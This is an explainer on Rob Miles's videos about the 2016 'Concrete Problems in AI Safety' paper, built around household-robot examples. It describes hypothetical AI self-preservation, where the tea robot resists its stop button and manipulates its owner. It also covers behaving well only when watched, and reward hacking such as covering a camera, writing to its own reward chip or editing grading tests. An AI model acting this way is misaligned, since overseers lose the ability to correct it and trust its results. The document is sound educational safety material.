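# Rob Miles's "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" videos and their household-robot examples

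## The series, the paper it explains and the robot they share

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a series of short YouTube videos that Robert Miles, a science communicator, made in 2017 and 2018. It explains, for people with no technical background, a 2016 research paper of the same name about how artificial intelligence systems can do harm by accident. Miles explains the paper mostly through short invented scenes in which a household robot does its job and wrecks something in the process. The paper also uses a robot as an example, one that cleans an office. Miles already had his own example robot, which fetched tea, before he took up the paper.

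### The paper

Six people wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016): Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups; John Schulman of OpenAI; Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford; and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. Much of the public argument about AI risk at the time concerned superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than any human. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper on 22 June, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". The six wanted problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once. They thought they could discuss accidents well without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion less precise. Olah acknowledged that the five problems they chose were "minor issues today", but the six were betting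 that the problems would grow along with the systems and that work on the minor versions would be useful later.

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that comes from poor design. Someone had a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the system they built for it caused harm they did not expect. A robbery committed with a working system is not an accident in this sense. The paper also leaves privacy, security, fairness and economic effects to others.

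The cleaning robot is an agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its goal is set by a reward function, a rule that scores what it does, for example by giving it one point for every mess it clears away. Through reinforcement learning, the robot can learn to mop without being programmed to do so. It tries something, receives its points, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them. After many rounds it scores well, though that may not always mean it cleans well. The designer's wishes can reach the robot only through the score, so if the score leaves out the furniture, the furniture doesn't affect which action the robot picks.

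The paper introduces each of its five problems with a question about this robot:

- Avoiding negative side effects: how do we stop it from disturbing its surroundings while it works, for instance by knocking over a vase because that way is faster?
- Avoiding reward hacking: how do we stop it from gaming its score? A robot that earns reward for an office with no visible mess might switch off its own vision.
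- Scalable oversight: how can it respect wishes that are too expensive to check often? It should bin a stray sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it can't ask the whole office about every object.
- Safe exploration: how can it experiment with mopping without ever trying a wet mop in an electrical socket?
- Robustness to distributional shift: how can it notice, and behave sensibly, when it is somewhere unlike the place where it trained? Habits from an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

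Amodei and colleagues sort the five problems by where the design went wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from a bad score, and they would persist even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Scalable oversight concerns a designer who knows what a good result looks like, or can ask someone who does, but can't check results often. With safe exploration and distributional shift, the score may be fine, but harm comes from trying things out during learning or from training data that were too limited or too unlike the real job.

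A robot suits this material better than, say, a speech recogniser would. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" points out that a system that only makes recommendations to people has limited scope for harm, whereas one that acts directly on the world can do damage before anyone can correct it. The danger of a robot putting a mop in a socket is also easy to understand without explanation.

### Miles and the Computerphile film

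Miles has a computer science degree from the University of Nottingham and dropped out of a doctorate in 2011, according to Liron Shapira, who interviewed him on *Doom Debates*. He runs his own YouTube channel and narrates another, Rational Animations. In a 2021 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *AI Safety and Solutions*, he said that Patreon supporters and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid for his videos, so he didn't have to chase views. He also said that people overestimate how much one has to simplify.

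He first presented the paper as a guest on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing. According to TheTVDB's online catalogue entry *Concrete Problems in AI Safety (Paper)* (2020), the video is nine minutes long and dates from 16 June 2017. In the transcript on VoiceTube, a site for people learning English, he goes through all five problems in turn. He describes the paper as a list of things that nobody yet knows how to do but that might be "doable in a year or two". He also recommends it to everyone, saying that anyone can read it. That is true of the introduction, but later parts are more technical. A few pages on, for example, the paper defines one of its terms as the Shannon capacity of a channel between an agent's actions and its environment.

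When asked how the paper approaches its subject, Miles describes the cleaning robot. In the video, this set-up is called "pretty similar" to the example of fetching a cup of tea without running over the baby, which regular viewers already knew.

### The tea, the baby and the stop button

The tea robot comes from a 20-minute Computerphile video of 3 March 2017, listed in TheTVDB's *AI "Stop Button" Problem* (2020). Someone has built a robot with general intelligence, able to reason about the whole world as a person can, and fitted it with a stop button. They ask it for a cup of tea. The robot is about to run over a baby in its way because its goal includes tea but nothing about babies. When the human reaches for the button, the robot fights to keep them away from it and may harm the baby on its way to the tea, according to Summify's machine-made summary, *AI "Stop Button" Problem*.

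The robot would resist being stopped, even without a fear of death, because stopping would keep it from delivering tea. Miles explained the mechanism in the Clearer Thinking interview with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible state of the world a number for how desirable it is. Here the number is 1 if there is a cup of tea on the desk and 0 if there isn't. The robot predicts where each available action leads and takes the one with the highest expected number. If carrying on gives it a 95% chance of delivering the tea, then carrying on is worth 0.95, while letting the human press the button means no tea and is worth 0. The robot therefore treats the button as an obstacle, like a locked kitchen door. An unsigned explainer that accompanies the film, *AI "Stop Button" Problem*, borrows a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

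The natural fix is to give the robot some reward for being switched off. Suppose delivering the tea is worth 1, the robot has a chance *p* of succeeding, and a press of the button is worth *b*. If *b* is smaller than *p*, the robot still does better by fighting. If *b* is larger, it does better by pressing the button itself immediately, without making the tea. According to Summify, the film gives the example of making the two rewards equal, in which case the robot shuts itself down because hitting a button is quicker and easier than making tea. The robot has no preference only when *b* exactly equals *p*, and *p* changes with every step it takes towards the kettle.

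If the button is somewhere the robot can't reach, the tea's arrival depends on the human's decision, so the robot has a reason to manipulate the human. It can be careful around the baby only while someone is watching. The film calls this "Volkswagen" behaviour, after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran clean only during emissions tests. Miles took the point further in 2021, saying that a clever enough robot behaves well until it has made sure nobody can turn it off, and then pursues its goal. Keeping the button secret also fails in the film, because a robot that learns about people will work out that they fit such buttons to robots.

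The builder wanted a corrigible robot, one that works with human attempts to correct it. A commenter in a Boing Boing forum thread, *How to solve the artificial intelligence "stop button" problem*, thought this easy, because a robot that wanted to do as much as possible of what its owner wants would have no reason to mind the button. The idea has some merit, but it replaces the goal in the scene with a much harder one, since someone now has to define "what you want" in terms that a machine can score. Miles returned to the question on 3 August 2017 in a sequel about one attempt to do that. TheTVDB's *Stop Button Solution?* (2020) names the method as Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning, in which a human and a machine work together towards the human's goals. Amodei and colleagues mention the same method in their paper, and add that practical systems of this kind were still a long way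 off.

Comparing the two robots helps a newcomer up to a point. Each has a goal that covers one thing, in a room full of other things that people value. When Miles retold the scene in 2021, he replaced the baby with a vase on a narrow plinth, which is very close to the paper's own example. But the tea robot has to understand what a button does, foresee that its owner will press it, and plan around that. The cleaning robot can break a vase without doing any of this. Miles made the same distinction using AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. AlphaGo deals only with the board, so its owners can switch it off without a struggle. The paper is mostly about systems that are like AlphaGo in this respect, and it mentions shutdown only in passing, as a problem "in its own right". A viewer who comes to the series straight from the stop button example could easily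 think that all five problems are about machines outwitting their owners.

Miles has doubts about the tea example. He told his interviewer that nothing real behaves quite like a utility maximiser, and a little later he dropped the example "because I don't like it". He said that any specific story about a very capable machine ends up sounding silly.

### The episodes

The numbered series on Miles's own channel covers the problems one at a time and at greater length. It has eight parts, two of which have half-numbers because they follow up on the previous episode. The last column of the table gives the paper's example for each topic, which may differ from Miles's.

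| Part | Title | Problem in the paper | The paper's cleaning-robot scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding Negative Side Effects | Side effects | Knocks over a vase to save time |
| 1.5 | Avoiding Positive Side Effects | Side effects | None |
| 2 | Empowerment | Side effects (a possible remedy) | Brings a bucket of water into a room full of electronics |
| 3 | Reward Hacking | Reward hacking | Switches off its vision and so finds no mess |
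| 3.5 | Reward Hacking Reloaded | Reward hacking | As for part 3 |
| 4 | What Can We Do About Reward Hacking? | Reward hacking (possible remedies) | As for part 3 |
| 5 | Scalable Supervision | Scalable oversight | Must tell a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone |
| 6 | Safe Exploration | Safe exploration | Puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |

The part numbers count videos rather than problems, so part 5 covers the paper's third problem. According to a web listing headed *Reward Hacking Reloaded Concrete Problems In Ai Safety Part 3 5*, part 4 presents three approaches to preventing reward hacking, and part 5 discusses why humans can't simply oversee their AI systems.

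In the Computerphile film, Miles uses both "scalable oversight", the term in most of the paper, and "scalable supervision", which he did not coin. The second term appears in the paper's abstract and in the list of problems in the slides for Amodei (2017), *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe*, a talk from 4 January of that year.

### Distributional shift

None of the eight titles names the paper's fifth problem, distributional shift. Miles explains it instead in the earlier Computerphile film, where he says that the term is complicated but "the concept is not". You train a system, it performs well, and then conditions change until they no longer match the training.

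A distribution here is the mix of situations that a system meets, including how often each occurs. If the mix in use differs from the mix in training, a system that does well in training is not guaranteed to do well in use. In an interview that the Future of Life Institute (2016) published that August, Amodei gave the example of a speech recogniser that fails on accents absent from its training.

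People struggle in unfamiliar situations too, Miles says, but they tend to notice that something is off. Many learning systems had no way of noticing, and went on giving answers that made no sense with as much confidence as before. The film's illustration is an out-of-date satnav. The car is on a new road which the map doesn't have, so as far as the satnav is concerned the driver is doing 70 miles an hour across a ploughed field, and it carries on giving directions regardless. (The example seems to be the interviewer's, since the next words in the VoiceTube transcript are "Yeah, exactly".)

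The satnav story illustrates misplaced confidence well, but it is slightly misleading about the problem. The satnav's error comes from an out-of-date map rather than from anything it learned, and an update will fix it. The story also suggests that the world has to change over time, when moving the system to a new place is enough. The paper's robot moves from an office to a factory, and the one in Olah's announcement moves from a factory to an office, where its habits may not be safe enough. The driver can also see the road, and Miles concedes that a satnav does little harm because it isn't driving the car and anyone can ignore it, whereas Amodei and colleagues worry most about silent bad decisions.

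Nobody can prepare a system for everything, so Miles suggests the more modest aim of a system that can at least recognise unfamiliar circumstances and ask a human for help. This connects distributional shift to scalable supervision, because a system that can ask only a few questions needs to know when to ask them. It also needs a reliable way to detect that circumstances are unfamiliar. In the 2021 interview Miles described an image classifier that labelled a picture as a panda with 60% confidence. After researchers added a layer of noise too faint for a person to see, it labelled the picture as a gibbon with 99% confidence. The researchers had chosen the noise carefully to fool the classifier, and changes in an office or on a factory floor would not be designed that way. Still, a rule such as "ask a human whenever confidence falls below 80%" would have referred the original picture to a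 human but accepted the wrong label for the altered one.

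## Explaining side effects and unsafe exploration with a tea-making robot

Four of Miles's episodes concern robots that damage their surroundings. Parts 1, 1.5 and 2 cover side effects, which are changes an agent makes to the world that its goal did not call for, and part 6 covers safe exploration. Miles explained side effects again in the 2021 Clearer Thinking interview, using the tea robot, in an order that works well for a newcomer. He started with a vase, added a penalty for changing the world, and then described the ways the penalty goes wrong.

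### The vase

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for putting a cup of tea on the desk and loses 0.1 points for each second it takes. The straight route to the desk goes through a vase on a narrow plinth. This route takes 10 seconds and scores 9.0. Going round the vase takes 12 seconds and scores 8.8, so the robot goes through the vase.

The robot may have predicted perfectly that it would break the vase, so an explainer should make clear that the problem isn't clumsiness. The vase is worth nothing in the robot's score, and the two seconds saved are worth 0.2. Raising the value of the tea to 1,000 points changes nothing, because the straight route still scores 0.2 higher. Making the robot smarter doesn't help either. Miles argues in the interview that almost everything trades off against almost everything else, and that a smarter agent finds more of these trades. The agent can give up anything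 the goal leaves out to get a little more of what the goal includes.

Deducting more than 0.2 points for breaking the vase would make this robot go around it, but the robot could damage many other things in the room. Amodei and colleagues mention electrical sockets and walls, and doubt that a designer could list them all. Miles imagines a designer who protects the 20 things they care about most, which leaves the 21st "still fair game".

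One proposed way to prevent side effects is an impact penalty, which takes points off when the robot changes the world in general. The argument for it is that people have mostly arranged their homes and offices the way they like them, so an accidental change is more likely to be bad than good.

Setting the size of the penalty is difficult because making tea also changes the world. It uses up a tea bag and some milk, and it heats the kettle. Suppose these unavoidable changes count as five units, the broken vase counts as one more, and each unit carries a penalty of *w*. The robot then scores 9.0 − 6*w* for the straight route, 8.8 − 5*w* for the detour and 0 for staying where it is. It takes the detour only if *w* is between 0.2 and 1.76. If *w* is lower, the robot takes the straight route and breaks the vase, and if *w* is higher, it stays where it is and makes no tea.

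In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has worked on side effects, described a way to find the right weight. The designer starts with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lowers it until the agent does something. She called this ad hoc and warned that a large step could skip the useful range. In the tea example, a designer who started at 18 and divided by ten each time would go from 1.8, which gives no tea, to 0.18, which gives a broken vase.

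### Choosing a baseline

An impact penalty also needs a baseline, the state of the world against which it measures change. The simplest baseline is the room as it was when the robot started. Miles grants that this would help, because the robot would put the tea back in the cupboard and close the door instead of leaving a mess.

Then a colleague comes in to make coffee. This also changes the kitchen, and the penalty counts changes no matter who caused them, so the robot has a reason to stop her. Krakovna calls this interference. She tested for it in a simulation where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a person who will eat it, and the agent has an unrelated errand on the other side of the belt. As she explained on AXRP, measuring changes from the starting state gives the agent an incentive to push the sushi off the belt, because in the starting state nobody has eaten it.

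Miles and the 2016 paper both next describe a better baseline, the world as it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The robot predicts what would happen if it sent no signals to its motors. In that prediction, the colleague makes her coffee as usual and the vase is still on its plinth. The robot is therefore no longer penalized when she makes coffee, but it is still penalized for breaking the vase.

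But doing nothing isn't always safe. In Miles's example, a driver travelling at 70 miles an hour on a motorway will crash if they do nothing. A penalty for departing from the outcome of doing nothing would then count keeping the car on the road as a large impact. Amodei and colleagues give the milder case of someone carrying a heavy box who suddenly stops.

The short version of the car example leaves out that the danger depends on when the agent starts doing nothing. If it starts while the car is parked outside the house, the baseline is safe. The baseline becomes a problem when it restarts during the journey, as it does in what researchers call the stepwise version, where the baseline at each moment is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Krakovna (2019) listed a car on a winding road among the open questions for this version in slides for a talk.

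*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a second case against restarting the baseline, and it fits the household robot better. The robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under a stepwise penalty with a good forecast, the robot incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. The open door then becomes the baseline, in which the vase breaks anyway, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. It would gain by closing the door if the penalty were measured from the beginning, when the door was shut.

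They recommend measuring from the beginning for this reason. Krakovna said on AXRP the following year that this also has a drawback. The longer an agent has been at work, the less its surroundings resemble a world in which it never acted, and the less informative the comparison becomes. She found none of the existing baselines satisfying and thought there might be no elegant one.

### Tea that leaves you thirsty

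Miles's account of the problem in the Clearer Thinking interview explains the odd title of Part 1.5, "Avoiding Positive Side Effects". You ask for a cup of tea without mentioning that you are thirsty, cold and short of caffeine. If the robot did nothing, you would stay that way, so the penalty for side effects applies to your relief as an unrequested change. If quenching your thirst counts as one unit of impact, a cup of tea you can't drink scores higher than a good one, as long as it still meets the robot's definition of tea.

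This scene is perhaps the most useful for teaching, because it shows that the penalty can work against the purpose of the task. People rarely want a thing for its own sake, and the benefits they want from it are seldom written into the goal. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna, raised the same problem using the example of a cure for cancer. The goal is the cure, but cured patients live longer and do things with their lives, and the penalty would discourage such a large change to the world.

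A related failure involves a robot that earns points for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the robot did nothing, the vase would reach the end and smash. *Worrying about the Vase*, a blog post about side effects, quotes Krakovna's description of an agent that saves the vase, collects its reward and then breaks the vase to return the world to the state it would have been in without the rescue. Researchers call this offsetting. Krakovna at first thought that a good penalty should rule it out, but closing the front door after opening it to go to the shop is also offsetting, and the owner wants the robot to do that. A penalty has to let the robot undo damage it causes without leading it to reverse the good it was sent to do.

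Miles concluded in 2021 that an agent can't tell which changes matter without already knowing a good deal about human values. If he sends a robot on an errand with a ten-pound note, he doesn't care whether it comes back with a different one, but he wouldn't accept even an identical replacement for an object of sentimental value. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, pointed out that moving a glass one foot along a table is trivial, whereas moving someone's head one foot kills them. Miles said that if a robot understood human values well enough to make these distinctions, you could probably use that understanding for something cleverer than minimizing change.

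Amodei and colleagues had noticed part of this difficulty in 2016. A spinning fan is either a constant feature or something that changes all the time, depending on how a designer describes the room to the robot. Krakovna agrees that no impact measure can be both useful and free of human values, but she thinks a rough rule about not wrecking things might be easier to specify than everything people want. Such a rule could also prevent catastrophes even when the agent gets the details of its task wrong, and she thinks a separate low-impact term would make a reward function easier for people to inspect. Miles's examples show that a penalty needs some knowledge of human values, but his doubts about the approach depend on the stronger claim that it needs nearly all of that knowledge, which the examples don't show.

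### Empowerment

An agent can also be dangerous because of what it is able to do, even if it has done no damage yet. Amodei and colleagues would prefer their cleaning robot to leave its bucket of water outside a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. An impact penalty does little to discourage the robot from bringing the bucket in, since the water hasn't damaged anything. They therefore considered penalising influence, and the best-known measure of influence is empowerment, the subject of part 2.

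Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and the future state of the world:

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here *s* is the current state, *A* is the agent's action, *S′* is the state that follows, and *p(a)* is the probability that the agent chooses each action. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much you learn about the outcome from knowing the action. Empowerment is the largest value this can take over all choices of *p(a)*. If each action always leads to the same outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A robot that can push a bin to any of four places has 2 bits. If it also has a bucket of water and two computers within reach, then for each position of the bin it can soak neither computer, either one or both. That makes 16 possible outcomes, so its empowerment rises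 to 4 bits even if it never spills the water.

Researchers had mostly used empowerment to make agents seek more control. In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because a corkscrew gives them more options. Agents built to increase their empowerment likewise avoid walls and pick up keys. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested penalizing empowerment instead of rewarding it.

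The paper then explains why penalizing empowerment would not quite work. Empowerment counts the outcomes an agent can choose between and ignores how much they differ. An agent that can either press a button that cuts the power to a million homes or leave it alone has one bit of empowerment, the same as for a desk lamp switch. Empowerment can also be high when nothing important changes. If someone in the room writes down everything the agent does, each action leads to a distinct state of the notebook, so empowerment is at its maximum. The penalty could even give the robot a reason to smash the vase, since smashing it now removes the option of smashing it later.

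*Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* proposes a safety filter that does the opposite, penalising moves that leave a robot with too little empowerment. A robot sliding off a ledge, for example, has almost no control over what happens next and probably can't recover. A designer might reasonably want both proposals, since the earlier one protects the robot's surroundings and this one protects its ability to recover.

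### Penalising lost options

Later impact measures were still based on an agent's options but penalised the agent for destroying them. Krakovna's proposal, relative reachability, compares the states of the world the agent could still reach after acting with those it could have reached under the baseline. Once the vase is broken, the robot can no longer reach any state that contains an intact vase, and it is penalised for losing each of those states.

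Some damage is repairable, so the measure also counts how long each state would take to reach. If the robot needs *n* steps to reach a state from where it has left things, and would have needed *n′* steps from the baseline, then in a world without chance events the penalty for that state is

$$\max(0,\ \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n})$$

where γ is a number a little below 1. Take γ as 0.9 and a state with an intact vase that is 2 steps away under the baseline. If the robot walks round the vase and the state is still 2 steps away, the penalty is 0. If it breaks the vase and repairing it would take 20 steps, the penalty is 0.81 − 0.12, or about 0.69. If the vase is beyond repair, the penalty is the full 0.81.

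The formula never goes below zero and counts only losses, which also makes the problem in the motorway example less severe. A car that is still on the road has more options than a wreck, so this penalty gives the driver almost no reason to crash. But it also gives little protection, because it does not penalize damage that the crash would have done anyway.

A cruder method is to check only whether the agent can return to its starting state. This fails for the tea-making robot because it can't return to that state once it has used the tea bag, so smashing the vase adds no further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point with the example of cooking an omelette, where breaking an egg and setting fire to the kitchen incur the same penalty.

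Researchers tested these ideas in gridworlds, simulations in which an agent moves from square to square. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had introduced a set of them, including tests for side effects and safe exploration, the year after the "Concrete Problems" paper called for toy environments of this kind. In the side-effects test, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Krakovna reported on AXRP that an ordinary agent and an agent with the return-to-start penalty both pushed the box into the corner. Agents using relative reachability moved it to a recoverable position, as did agents using attainable utility preservation, a similar method based on how well the agent could still pursue other goals.

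The 2020 paper argues that lost options matter because someone may want another task done in the same place later, such as putting flowers in the vase. The agent therefore earns extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but only those that would have been achievable if it had followed the baseline. This condition removes the agent's incentive to take food away from people. The paper proves that the method works when events are predictable. Krakovna said in 2021 that she had no satisfactory version for when events are partly random.

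By her account, SafeLife was the most complex environment in which anyone had tried an impact measure by then. The results there were encouraging, but she still wanted to see a test in which an agent crosses a realistic room with vases in it. Some side effects don't reduce future options, but people may still care about them, according to a post about relative reachability on the Future of Life Institute site. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker observes that Krakovna, Turner and others have typically looked at physical side effects, such as the broken vase. "Epistemic" means to do with knowledge. If the tea robot puts the sugar back in a different cupboard, nothing is broken, but its owner now has a false belief about where the sugar is.

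### Safe exploration

The robot that broke the vase may have known what would happen, but the robot in part 6 doesn't know what its actions will do. Amodei and colleagues worry that such a robot could put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Deducting a million points for this won't prevent it if the robot learns only from its own experience, because it discovers the deduction after the mop is in the socket.

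In the Computerphile film, Miles reuses the baby from his tea story, which could confuse people who remember it. The baby in that story was in the way of the robot making tea, but in the film he worries about a robot that runs over the baby to see what happens. According to the VoiceTube transcript, he says there are some actions you don't want a system "to try even once".

Even a small risk per move adds up when a robot explores at random. Suppose that 1% of possible moves are ruinous and the robot makes 100 random moves. The chance that it avoids disaster is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Making ruinous moves rarer doesn't help if the robot needs proportionally more moves to learn. If one move in a million is ruinous and the robot makes a million random moves, the chance of disaster is still about 63%.

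Real learning agents do sometimes explore by making random moves. In a common method called epsilon-greedy, the agent takes what looks like the best action most of the time and a random one otherwise. Another method, R-max, treats anything untried as promising, which for this robot would include the socket. Amodei and colleagues add that more purposeful exploration could do more harm than random moves, since the agent may stick to a bad plan.

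People avoid most of this by knowing a little in advance. The paper gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and could buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. For a robot, the simplest equivalent is a fixed rule, such as a built-in routine that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, whatever it was trying to learn. This works only if the designers can name every hazard beforehand. Otherwise, it runs into the problem of the 21st item. On a podcast from Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, Revan MacQueen discusses hard limits of this sort and human involvement for AI agents in water treatment.

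In simulation, the robot can make mistakes without doing harm, such as putting a mop in an electrical socket a thousand times. But the simulator has to include the hazard. If the simulated sockets carry no current, the robot learns that putting a mop in them is safe. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that some practice in the real world will probably always be necessary, and suggests that robots learn about dangers in simulation and then explore more cautiously outside it.

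A robot can also start by copying a person who mops well and then try only small variations, which reduces the number of blind experiments. However, a good cleaner never takes a wet mop near the socket, so the robot doesn't see that mistake in the recordings or learn from them why it matters. Tighter limits on variations also make the robot less likely to find a better method than its teacher's.

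Under bounded exploration, the robot can try anything inside an area where even the worst move is recoverable. The paper's example is a quadcopter high above the ground, which has time to recover from a bad manoeuvre. For a mopping robot, the safe area might be a tiled room with no sockets. Someone has to know beforehand that the area is safe, or have a model accurate enough to predict which moves would take the robot out of it. The robot also can't learn to clean the office if it never leaves the tiled room.

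The designer can also change what the robot maximises. Suppose one way of mopping earns 2 points 99% of the time and loses 100 points the other 1%, while a safer way always earns 0.9. A robot that maximises its average score picks the risky way, which averages 0.98. If the robot instead judges each option by its worst result, it picks the safer way. These methods help only if the robot can roughly predict the worst result before it happens. In 2016 nobody had yet tried them with deep neural networks.

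Finally, the robot can ask a person before doing anything risky. This takes up the person's time, and the robot may need to act faster than anyone can judge. It must also be able to tell which actions are risky enough to ask about, and it needs something safe to do until the answer comes. A robot with a mop can stand still, but a car at 70 miles an hour can't, so human approval needs the same safe default that the impact penalty lacked.

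## Explaining reward hacking and limited supervision with a cleaning robot

Parts 3, 3.5 and 4 of the series cover reward hacking, in which a robot scores highly in a way its designers did not intend. Such a robot may not do its job at all, whereas the robot that broke the vase still delivered the tea. Part 5 covers supervision.

### The covered camera and the made-up mess

Amodei and colleagues describe two ways for an office robot to game its score, one of which is to cover its camera. Suppose an office has five messes and the robot can clean one per step. At the end of every step, it loses a point for each mess it can still see. If it cleans at every step, it sees four messes after the first step, then three, two, one and none, and scores −10. If it covers its camera in the first step, it sees no messes from then on and scores 0. No behaviour scores higher than 0, so better training only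 makes the robot more likely to cover the camera.

Suppose the designer instead gives a point for each mess cleaned. The robot can't clean without seeing, so covering the camera earns nothing. But if it cleans only the messes already there, it runs out after five steps and earns only 5 points over 100 steps. If it then repeatedly tips out a bin and clears up the mess, it gains a point every two steps. That adds 47 points in the remaining 95 steps, for a total of 52. The office ends up equally clean either way, so an owner who looks in only at the end of the day can't tell whether the robot made extra messes.

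The fix here removed one hack and created another. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Miles said people often design reward functions this way, by seeing what the system does wrong, fixing that, and then seeing what it does wrong next.

Both scenes can mislead by making the robot look cunning. A reader of *AI Safety 101 Reward*, an introduction on the LessWrong forum, objected to its statement that an agent will do everything it can to maximise its reward. The reader preferred to say that reward reinforces whatever behaviour earned it, and that an agent that explores well is more likely to find bad behaviour that scores highly. On this account, a robot that learns by trial and error picks up the habit of covering its camera only after doing so by accident, perhaps by backing into a curtain, and until then it might clean properly for years. A robot that plans ahead, like the one in Miles's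 tea story, could work out the trick without first doing it by accident.

Trial and error can produce strange results without any cunning. In a racing game, an agent controlling a boat went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, it scored 20% more on average than human players. Amodei and colleagues mention a program that evolved a circuit to keep time. The circuit turned out to be a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby computer.

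### Why the score and the job come apart

The web listing *Reward Hacking Reloaded Concrete Problems In Ai Safety Part 3 5* names three causes of reward hacking for part 3.5: partially observed goals, Goodhart's law and wireheading. The 2016 paper lists six: these three, bugs in complicated systems, scores that depend on abstract concepts, and feedback loops in which a score reinforces itself.

The covered camera is an example of a partially observed goal. The owner wants a clean office, but the score can depend only on what the robot's sensors detect. Amodei and colleagues point out that, in theory, some score based on the robot's actions and observations always matches the true goal. Such a score might keep penalizing the robot for every mess it had seen and not yet cleaned, even with its camera covered. But the score would have to account for everything the robot had done and seen, which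 usually makes it too hard to use.

Goodhart's law explains the made-up messes. A high count of cleaned messes was a good sign of a cleaner office as long as the robot wasn't rewarded for it. Once the count became the target, the robot could raise it without making the office cleaner. In the paper's example, a robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies pours bleach down the drain. Miles uses the example of school tests, which measure learning fairly well until pupils start to train for them.

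Goodhart's law still applies if the designer replaces the count with a measure learned from examples. Miles describes using an image classifier to generate the most dog-like picture possible. The result looks nothing like a dog, because the search ends up far from the photographs that the classifier learned from. If the designer trained a network on photographs of clean rooms and rewarded the robot according to the network's score, the best-scoring room might not look like a clean room either.

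In wireheading, the robot takes control of the mechanism that delivers its reward. The count of cleaned messes has to be stored somewhere, such as in a memory chip, and a robot that can write to the chip can give itself a million points. If a person enters the score by hand, the robot has a reason to coerce that person. Amodei and colleagues think this form of reward hacking is particularly hard to avoid. Wireheading overlaps with the covered-camera case, since their example of it is a game-playing agent that tampers with the sensor counting its score. An explainer can distinguish the two by pointing out that covering the camera gives a working scoring rule bad information, whereas writing to the chip bypasses the rule.

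Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave the problem a formal definition. Call what the owner really wants the true reward, and the score the robot receives the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two behaviours, π and π′, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

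where *J* is the total reward a behaviour can expect to earn. If π is honest cleaning and π′ is covering the camera, the proxy prefers π′ by 0 to −10, while the owner prefers π.

A score can leave something out without being hackable. Suppose a clean kitchen is worth 3 to the owner, a clean bedroom 2 and a clean attic 1.5, and the score ignores the attic. If the robot has time for only one room, the score still ranks the rooms correctly. But if the robot can clean either the kitchen or both of the other rooms, the kitchen scores 3 and the other two rooms score only 2, even though they are worth 3.5 to the owner. The same score is now hackable because the robot can do more.

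Skalse and colleagues proved that if the robot can follow any policy, including random mixtures of actions, almost every proxy is hackable. The exceptions are a proxy that ranks all behaviours exactly as the owner does, and trivial cases in which either the proxy or the owner rates everything as equally good. This standard is strict because a proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the owner's ranking of any two behaviours, even if the robot would never choose either.

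### Trying the remedies on the robot

The listing does not name the three approaches in part 4. Amodei and colleagues suggest ten, and the two robots help show how much each approach can do.

Careful engineering, such as thorough testing and isolating the agent from its reward signal, could stop the robot from writing to the chip. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* includes a modern equivalent, preventing a model from editing the tests that grade it. Neither measure prevents the made-up messes, because the counter works correctly in that case.

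Several other proposals aim to prevent tampering. The designer could fix the reward function before the robot starts work, although the function then can't improve with experience. They could hide from the robot how its score is produced, or make it indifferent to changes in the scoring mechanism. They could also score the robot's plans before it acts and take points off for planning to take over its score, since nobody can penalise the robot once it has done so. The paper compares such a robot to a person who would enjoy an addictive drug after taking it but doesn't want to become an addict.

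Using several scores at once makes some hacks harder. Suppose the office also has a ceiling camera, and the robot gets the lower of the two cameras' scores. Cleaning up the messes still scores −10. If the robot covers only its own camera, the ceiling camera sees five messes on each of 100 steps, and the score is −500. But if the robot switches off the lights, neither camera sees anything and the score is 0 again.

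The designer could also make the scorer an agent that looks for cheating, though it would need to be more capable than the robot. If the score comes from a neural network, the designer can train the network on inputs chosen to fool it, but this helps only with that kind of error. Developers of language models now add monitors for similar reasons. *Steering RL Training* tested penalizing attempts that a monitor flagged as reward hacking and, separately, excluding them from training. Both methods prevented hacking when the monitor was always accurate, and the model performed at least as well as one trained with no opportunity to hack.

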